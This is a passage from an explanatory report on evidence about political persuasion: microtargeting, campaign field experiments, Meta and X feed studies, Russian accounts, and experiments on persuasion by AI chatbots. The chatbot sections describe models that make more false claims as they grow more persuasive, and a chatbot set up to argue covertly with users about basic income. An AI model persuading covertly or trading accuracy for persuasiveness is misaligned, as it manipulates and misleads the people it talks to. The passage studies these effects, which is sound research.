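Tailoring may have added so little because the four methods produced largely the same arguments, though in different wording and styles. The researchers found this by having GPT-4o, a newer version of the model, summarise the main argument of each message in one sentence, and then comparing the summaries. In terms of the railway example, GPT-4 seems to have written to nearly everyone about cheap fares in slightly different ways. This made the comparison fair, because the researchers wanted the methods to differ only in presentation. But it leaves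 open whether a model could do better by choosing a different argument for each person.

### Results that disagree, and newer models

Researchers disagree about whether tailoring has been shown to make political messages more persuasive. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed the evidence and found that none of the three studies that had directly measured attitudes showed a significant difference between targeted and untargeted AI messages. Months later, Carrella and colleagues called the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established".

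Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In several studies of personality matching, the subject Carrella and colleagues work on, participants say how persuasive an ad seems. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people may think better of a message without changing their attitude to its subject. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, estimated that matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. It counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the figure isn't an estimate of votes or changed opinions. The psychologist Tom Stafford adds in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the differences between ads and between people in the study were far larger than the benefit of matching.

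Matz and colleagues went beyond ratings by asking how much of $100 people would give to a politician. A participant one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. The study again compared matched messages with mismatched ones.

More recent experiments have not settled whether tailoring makes political messages more persuasive. According to the LSE Impact Blog (2025), researchers who tailored climate messages to individuals, which they call "nano-targeting", found that it was not "a uniquely powerful persuasion weapon". Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, analysed conversations with newer models and found that people changed their opinions slightly more when the model had tailored its messages. This difference was about a fifth of the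 difference associated with urging people to act. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused these differences. A model may get more information about people who are already open to persuasion, and it may urge people to act only after they agree.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) treats a disputed finding as settled. It describes a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization" but cites only one study, of GPT-4, as support. The researchers therefore personalised the messages from every model they tested and gave only the control group unpersonalised, neutral texts. This design lets them compare the models but not test whether personalisation makes the messages more persuasive.

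### From the survey to ordinary life

In a survey experiment, people receive the message, usually pay attention to it and give their opinion before they have had time to forget it, so the measured effect is close to an upper limit on what one such message would do outside the survey. A whole campaign could have a larger effect because it may reach the same voter hundreds of times. Coppock and colleagues measured only the effect of one more ad during a campaign in which hundreds of thousands had aired. If each ad had added as much as the last, the total effect could have been large.

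Velez and colleagues measured how much guaranteed exposure matters. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for eight weeks and had it quietly argue with some of them about basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics, 40 percent of this group never encountered an argument about basic income. The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The study tested conversations instead of ads, and the quiet arguments were also shorter and weaker. Still, a campaign that multiplied the effect of a survey message by the number of voters it hoped to reach could overestimate its impact by a similar factor.

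Because survey experiments make everyone look at the message, they can also miss one advantage of tailoring. Outside a survey, a message about student debt may catch a student's eye when a general one about the economy would not. If tailoring works mainly by getting people to look, these experiments will find little or no benefit from it.

Most of these experiments show people a single message, but voters in a campaign also hear from the other side. Coppock and colleagues found that an additional ad affected people in battleground states, who see many more ads from both parties, about as much as it affected people elsewhere. This indirect evidence suggests that a crowded campaign doesn't make each ad much less effective, although it is little help in estimating the net effect once both sides have advertised.

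Effects can also fade quickly, as those of campaign ads did in earlier research cited by Coppock and colleagues. By contrast, when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it, about 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. A campaign that wants votes in November needs to know how much of an effect will last until then, and researchers can't measure that by questioning people a few minutes after the message.

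## Field experiments in elections and on social media feeds

Researchers can test whether a message still matters on election day by having a real campaign contact some randomly chosen voters and leave others alone. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact in the last two months before an American general election has no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose. The earlier studies suggested that campaigns persuaded about one in 800 of the voters they contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

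Most of this evidence concerns letters, phone calls and visits, with less on television and online ads. Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested door-to-door visits by the canvassing organisation Working America, mostly in the final two months of the 2016 campaign. Conversations at the door usually raise turnout more than letters do, so they seemed the most likely to change votes too. Few of these voters were visited by anyone else trying to persuade them, so fatigue with canvassers probably doesn't explain why the visits failed.

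Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to party labels and to everything else that voters hear. By November, most people know each candidate's party and have already taken in what they care to remember from the news. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, campaign contact did change votes. Contact long before a general election also shifted opinion when researchers measured it immediately, by about 3 percentage points on average if one unusually noisy study is excluded. Only two of the earlier studies checked whether such gains lasted, and in both they faded.

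Targeting did help Working America in some races. The organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on similar people. Kalla and Broockman reported in a summary for campaigners that, in one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. The gain was large, but the method is expensive and found persuadable groups in only some elections. It also depended on testing messages on voters rather than predicting their personalities.

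### An $8.9 million digital campaign

A pollster compared testing a single letter or ad to giving someone one potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered this objection in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by testing eight months of advertising at once. Acronym, a left-leaning group, spent $8.9 million in 2020 on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, and withheld the ads from a random group of voters.

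Acronym's targeting was fairly simple. It used scores that predicted how likely each voter was to support Trump and to vote at all, and picked people in the middle of both scales. From July, it also left out people who scored high on both education and attention to politics. Facebook reported finding accounts for about 60 percent of the people on the list, who saw an average of 754 of the ads.

Voting records for 2 million people showed almost no change in average turnout (−0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. This 0.7-point difference helped Biden, but its confidence interval ran from about zero to 1.4.

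These votes were expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person on its list, including people Facebook couldn't find. If it spent the money evenly, each extra voter among the Biden leaners cost nearly $700, and some of those extra voters presumably voted for Trump. The ads would look like better value if they also changed how people voted, but Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on that. They had also lost some of Acronym's records and could analyse only voters aged 55 or under.

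### Who saw political ads in 2020

In their 2017 calculation, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had to assume how persuasive false news stories were. They later measured the effect of political ads directly. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), they and their colleagues removed these ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

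Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and about 194,000 agreed to take part. Many dropped out before the experiment began, and Meta assigned others to different studies. The final samples for the ad study were 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers weighted the samples to resemble each platform's users, but people who accept such an invitation may differ from other users in ways that weighting can't correct.

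Meta's internal data on the control group also showed how campaigns actually targeted their ads. Facebook users saw an average of 23 political ads a week, but half saw nine or fewer, and the top 1 percent saw at least 175. Democratic presidential ads went mainly to Democrats and Republican ones mainly to Republicans. The strongest partisans saw the most, while independents and undecided voters saw fewer.

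About 62 percent of the political ads on Facebook were "list-targeted", which means that the advertiser had supplied data about whom to reach. Campaigns did this in three ways, often in combination:

- They uploaded a list of people, such as past donors.
- They aimed ads at people who had visited their website.
- They asked Facebook to find users who resembled the people on a list.

Campaigns seldom aimed narrowly at one sex or age group. Nearly three-quarters of political ads went to audiences that were between 40 and 60 percent male, although about 15 percent went almost entirely to one sex.

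Of the presidential ads that the control group saw, 46 percent asked for donations, 26 percent tried to persuade, 17 percent collected people's details and 5.5 percent sold merchandise. Persuasion was the most common aim only in ads that reached the other party's supporters. The typical targeted ad in 2020 asked a supporter for money, whereas Christopher Wylie had described Cambridge Analytica as targeting people's "inner demons".

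### Six weeks without the ads

On both platforms, Meta replaced every political ad in one group's feeds with a non-political one. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the list-targeted ads. Other political ads filled some of the gaps, so this group still saw about 10 political ads a week, but presidential ads, narrowly defined, fell from 4.7 a week to 0.55.

Allcott and colleagues chose nine main outcomes in advance, including political knowledge, belief that the election was legitimate, political participation, opinion of Trump, turnout, vote choice and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant effect on any of the nine.

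The confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarization, legitimacy and participation, and above 0.024 on opinion of Trump. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The intervals also ruled out effects on self-reported turnout above about 0.7 percentage points. A proof of the paper gives this figure as 0.0069 percentage points, but the cost calculations in the same proof show that it is a proportion.

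In the one result that stood out, people who saw no list-targeted ads reported more votes for Trump, by 0.027 on a scale where a Trump vote counts as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. This would suggest that targeted ads had helped Biden, which isn't absurd, because about two-thirds of the presidential ads were Democratic. The p-value was 0.0069, which is low for a single test, but the study had 27 main tests, covering nine outcomes for each of three treatment groups. If those tests were independent and the ads had no effect at all, at least one p-value this low would still turn up about one time in six.

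Allcott and colleagues give three further reasons to doubt it:

1. Removing all political ads had no such effect on votes, although most presidential ads were list-targeted.
2. The result came mainly from people whom the researchers expected to see few political ads, and they should have been affected least.
3. Opinions of Trump, views on policy and votes in state-level races didn't move in the same direction.

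The third reason is the strongest, because targeted ads are unlikely to have changed votes for president without changing people's opinion of the candidate.

### What "no detectable effect" allows

Removing every political ad removes both parties' ads, so opposite effects could cancel out in the average. Because people mostly saw their own party's ads, Allcott and colleagues could also estimate the effect of each party's ads separately and compare it with what the ads cost.

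The average partisan on Facebook saw 137 political ads in six weeks. By a broad definition, 62 percent of them were about the presidential race, and they saw about 55 more presidential ads for their own party than for the other. At an average price of $25.10 per thousand, those 55 extra ads cost $1.39 per person.

People who saw the ads gave their own party's candidate an estimated 0.020 more net votes each than people who didn't. Net votes are a candidate's votes minus the opponent's, so a voter who switches sides counts twice. Dividing 0.020 by $1.39 gives about 14 net votes per $1,000. The estimate depends heavily on which ads count as presidential:

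| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Extra ads for a person's own party | 55 | 22 |
| Cost of those ads | $1.39 | $0.54 |
| Net votes per $1,000, best estimate | 14 | 37 |
| Net votes per $1,000, 95% interval | −1 to 30 | −3 to 77 |

Allcott and colleagues compare the broad figures with an earlier estimate for television of about six votes per $1,000. Their data are compatible with ads that did nothing, but also with ads that were five times as cost-effective as television. The fundraising data are likewise compatible with no effect, but also with up to $2,208 in extra donations per $1,000 spent. The study therefore doesn't show that Facebook ads are worthless.

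The ads cost so little that even a tiny effect would make them worth buying. Two net votes per 100 people could decide a close race if only one party advertised, but in 2020 both did. If the separate best estimates for Democrats and Republicans are right, Biden's net gain among these users would have been about 0.9 votes per 100. That may be too high, since opinions of Trump hardly changed.

The study covers only the last six weeks of a race in which most voters had made up their minds. Ads might have more effect earlier in a race, or for little-known candidates. The study also can't show how much targeting adds, because Meta removed the list-targeted ads instead of showing them to a less carefully chosen audience.

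### Facebook's message to voters

Facebook can also influence an election without selling an ad. One of the two experiments that Zuboff cited took place on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook showed 60 million American adults a reminder to vote, with a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 people saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

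The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect.

People also became more likely to vote when their close friends saw the message. Bond and colleagues estimated that it brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) analysed a repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 points and a total of about 270,000 extra voters. The direct effect was distinguishable from zero only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, but the adjustment is reasonable and the result agrees with the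 earlier one.

Zuboff was right that Facebook had changed what people did in the real world. The change was small for each person, and the message didn't favor a candidate, but 340,000 votes is a lot given that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537. A platform that showed a reminder to vote mainly to one party's supporters could help that party without persuading anyone to change sides. This might be hard for outsiders to notice, which is a good reason for them to want access to a platform's records.

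The friends' votes also show a weakness in ordinary experiments, which compare a treated group with a control group. Because 98 percent of users saw the message with faces, people in the control group had many friends who had seen it. Comparing the two groups could therefore measure only the effect of seeing the message oneself. Bond and colleagues had to compare people with different numbers of treated friends to find the larger, indirect effect.

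### Russian accounts in 2016

During the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook later said that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian content over two years.

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and collected the posts in their feeds to measure what they could have seen. By their estimate, 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans had about nine times as much as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained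 about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Changes in policy views and choice of candidate didn't differ noticeably between people with more exposure and those with less. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. But he won Michigan by about 0.2 points, so the comparison is less reassuring than they suggest.

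Even so, a rough calculation suggests that these posts are unlikely to have decided the election. If the true effect was at the top of the interval and every vote Trump gained came from Hillary Clinton, the margin among Twitter users would have moved by about 1.6 points. Only 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so the margin among all voters would have moved by about 0.3 points. That could have changed the result in Michigan, but not in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three states to win.

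The study was observational, so people with more exposure may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. It also covered only Twitter and did not examine the hacking of Democratic emails. Aggarwal and colleagues address Facebook indirectly. Because Acronym's $8.9 million campaign had little effect on turnout, they consider it implausible that $150,000 of Russian ads changed enough people's turnout to decide the election.

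### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Critics of social media often worry less about ads than about the algorithm that chooses which posts people see. Meta and academic researchers tested this in the same 2020 project that produced the ad study. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists four papers from the project that appeared on one day in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments:

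- One replaced the algorithm's selection with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.
- Another removed posts that friends had reshared.
- A third reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics.

The changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed made them use the platforms less. None had a detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

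In a 2024 letter in Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed what the chronological-feed experiment had compared. They pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the control group used. The experiment had found more content from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed, and readers could wrongly conclude from this that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

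The objection is weaker against the findings on attitudes. The control group had an unusually cautious algorithm for part of the experiment, so the study can't rule out that the normal one would have affected people more, but the critics didn't show that it would have.

In another experiment, the project paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. According to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, and had no significant effect on polarization.

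### Experiments on X that found effects

People in the Meta experiments had been using the algorithm for years before researchers switched it off. If it had already changed their views, a few weeks without it might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by switching an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation.

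About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among these people, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

| Opinion | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 |

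An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it moved the index by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 percent of the chronological feed to 11.3 percent of the algorithmic one. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they switched back. This may explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect.

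Only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed, so the intervals are wide and the effects could be much smaller than the estimates in the table. These people had also chosen not to use the default setting, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from most users. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents. X has changed its algorithm since 2023, and other platforms' algorithms may promote different content.

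*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a different kind of test, in which the researchers themselves changed the order of posts. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted X's feed each time it loaded. Software picked out the political posts and scored them for hostility to the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved high-scoring posts up for some people and down for others. This changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

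The experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect hostility between parties, at least briefly. It doesn't show how much X's own algorithm affects it, and Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when they tested that algorithm. Critics who say that feeds can influence politics now have direct evidence, but only of modest shifts on some questions.

### Slow effects and effects on everyone

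The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that a few weeks may be too short to change a political identity. Small effects could also add up. Suppose a platform makes its users 0.005 standard deviations more hostile to the other party every six weeks, and the effect never fades. Even the ad-removal study could exclude only effects above 0.043 standard deviations, so an experiment of that size would miss the six-week change. After ten years, users would be about 0.43 standard deviations more hostile.

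Experiments on individuals can also miss changes that reach everyone. If politicians become more aggressive because feeds reward aggression, someone who leaves Facebook will still see them on television and hear about them from friends. People who left and people who stayed would then have similar opinions, even if the platform had changed the country's politics. Kalla and Broockman's experiments likewise didn't measure how campaigns can affect elections through news coverage or a candidate's choice of policies.

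This isn't evidence that large hidden effects exist, because short experiments would give the same results whether slow effects were large, small or absent. Other data can narrow the range. Since 1978, affective polarization has grown by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations per decade, half as much as the imaginary platform would add among its users. If most Americans used such a platform, polarization would be rising much faster than that, unless something else was reducing it. Polarization was also growing long before Facebook existed. To look for a large, slow effect, researchers can compare places where a platform arrived at different times, which would also detect changes among people who never use it.

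## Experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Altman gave no evidence in the one-sentence post, which University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, and didn't explain how persuasive "superhuman" was. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) presented the prediction to Fox News readers as a warning. In a report on an early experiment with GPT-4, New Atlas wrote that AI seemed likely to become "an unprecedented persuasion machine".

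Altman's company sells a chatbot, so Lee's warning was an inherited claim. Researchers could test it much more easily than Cambridge Analytica's claim, because they could recruit volunteers to talk to the chatbot.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest test was run by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, reports their three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100, and later rated it again. Between the two ratings, the treatment group talked for up to ten turns with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine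 minutes on average.

The researchers report effects in percentage points on the agreement scale, not as the percentage of people who changed sides. An effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a few people moved much further.

In the last experiment, four leading commercial models moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Much of this effect came from conversation. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller.

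Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
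| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

To pick the best reply, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. Training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so OpenAI's restrictions on its own chatbot wouldn't stop a campaign from using an open model.

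Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also demographic and political details. They trained some models to use this information. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5 percent of the effect that the models had without the data, and no method added more than one point. Earlier studies of single tailored messages were too small to detect a benefit of this size.

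Models instructed to provide facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models that researchers simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that psychologists had recommended, appealing to the other person's moral values and asking sympathetic questions, did worse than the simple instruction. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested.

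This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so the instructions may also have improved the arguments in other ways. The instruction to use facts also doesn't make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the same instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

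The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Across the Science study, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of claims as accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its figure from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the best methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1, but would get 30 percent of its claims wrong. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

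A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect.

### A debate in which personal data helped

Francesco Salvi and colleagues had found a more worrying result about personal data in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate an assigned topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the information, its lead was smaller and could have been due to chance.

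The 64 percent comes from comparing GPT-4 with people, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the data. A study of 900 people with four kinds of opponent is too small to measure precisely the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a gain of less than half a point.

The format may also matter. Salvi's debates had fixed stages for opening statements, rebuttals and conclusions, and each side had only a few minutes. With so little time, it may help to know in advance which argument will appeal to someone. In the Science study, people could spend up to ten turns explaining what they thought, so even a model without a profile could adapt to them. The two studies also used different models. Personal data may therefore have helped GPT-4 substantially in Salvi's debates, but the larger Science study is better evidence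 about chatbots and political issues in general.

### Conversations about real candidates

People usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about individual policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed people's preferences more than video ads typically do.

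In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by less than 2. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans had heard about Trump for years, so they may have had less to learn. Arguments based on facts worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* But the chatbots made some false claims despite instructions to be truthful. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

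Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have made them wary, but they had also agreed to take part and were prepared to listen. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change a preference between real candidates, but it does not show how many voters would let a chatbot try to persuade them.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Judging whether the chatbots' persuasion was superhuman requires a comparison with people. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science on the two 2025 studies, concluded that AI could be persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with some of the best human persuaders they could find.

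The researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also tested ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and professional fundraisers whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. Participants talked by text and weren't told whether their partner was human. The table shows how much each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

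| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They then used about 50% more facts than before, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two studies, the researchers estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually, and none had a higher estimate than the AI.

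The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers made its delays and message lengths similar to a person's. Without these limits, it answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Its advantage in text may therefore not carry over to speech, where neither side can deliver 300 words in a second.

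Altman's prediction has come true for text conversations, in the sense that AI is more persuasive than human experts. The models included GPT-4o, which was far from superhuman in general intelligence. A critic who dismissed the prediction in 2023 as sales talk would have been wrong. But no experiment has found a machine that can talk almost anyone into anything, which "superhuman" might also suggest. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

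Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered the study under the heading "Superpersuasion" and reported that two Anthropic models were the strongest persuaders. Clark has an interest in Anthropic's success, but the British government's institute and the universities ran the tests.

The effect had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

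### Opinions, actions and ordinary use

Chatbots can also influence what people do. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave. Professional fundraisers raised 7 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot led people to sign real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page and entered their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. Instructing the chatbot to use facts, one of the best strategies for changing opinions,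 was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. This is limited evidence, because the second experiment compared only eight methods, all of which raised signing by 16 to 24 points. A campaign may still want one chatbot to get its supporters to vote and another to win over its opponents.

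Chatbots have also outperformed campaign ads in a direct comparison. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, four models raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad lasting up to a minute. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

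Outside experiments, people have to choose to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that quietly argued about basic income for eight weeks. The subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations with the people it was meant to persuade. When it did, the sentences that mentioned it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

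A company could make its chatbot push users harder, but then more of them would notice. It could also train a model to persuade more subtly, which Velez and colleagues didn't test. Their result is good evidence that a company can't easily persuade users covertly by changing a chatbot's instructions, but it is less informative about a campaign that openly invites voters to talk to a chatbot.

### Profiles were the wrong worry, and ads the wrong comparison

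After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, critics expected the danger to come from detailed personal profiles. In the largest chatbot study, a model without a profile of the person had about 95 percent of the persuasive effect of a model with one. Laws that restrict personal data may protect people's privacy, but they would hardly make such a chatbot less persuasive. Critics who had concentrated on profiles would have missed that a model's ability to supply dozens of claims in a few minutes mattered more.

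It was also a mistake to infer from the weak effects of ads that AI couldn't persuade. Experiments on ads could show only that sellers had exaggerated the power of ads. A campaign ad typically gives people half a minute of material about a candidate they already know, whereas a chatbot can spend nine minutes on an issue they have barely considered and answer their objections as they raise them.

### From a laboratory effect to an election result

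Suppose a state votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month and its supporters offer voters a persuasive chatbot. To estimate how many votes the chatbot could change, one can multiply its effect in the laboratory by the share of voters who would talk to it and by the share of the effect that would last.

1. The laboratory effect is 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues measured this after one openly persuasive conversation, by treating support for such an income as a "yes" vote and every other answer as a "no". The chatbot argued against people's existing views, so the figure applies to voters who start out on the other side.
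2. The share of all voters who start out on the other side and have such a conversation is assumed to be 5 percent.
3. The share of the effect that lasts until the vote is assumed to be 40 percent, about what remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o about other issues.

Multiplying 21 points by 0.05 and 0.40 gives 0.42 points, a fiftieth of the laboratory effect. The gap between the two sides would change by twice as much, or 0.84 points, which could decide a close vote.

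The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows the gain in the "yes" share for different assumed audiences. In the last column, 14 percent of the effect is assumed to last, the share that remained several months after the contest with expert persuaders.

| Voters reached (assumed) | Gain if 40% lasts (points) | Gain if 14% lasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
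| 30% | 2.5 | 0.88 |

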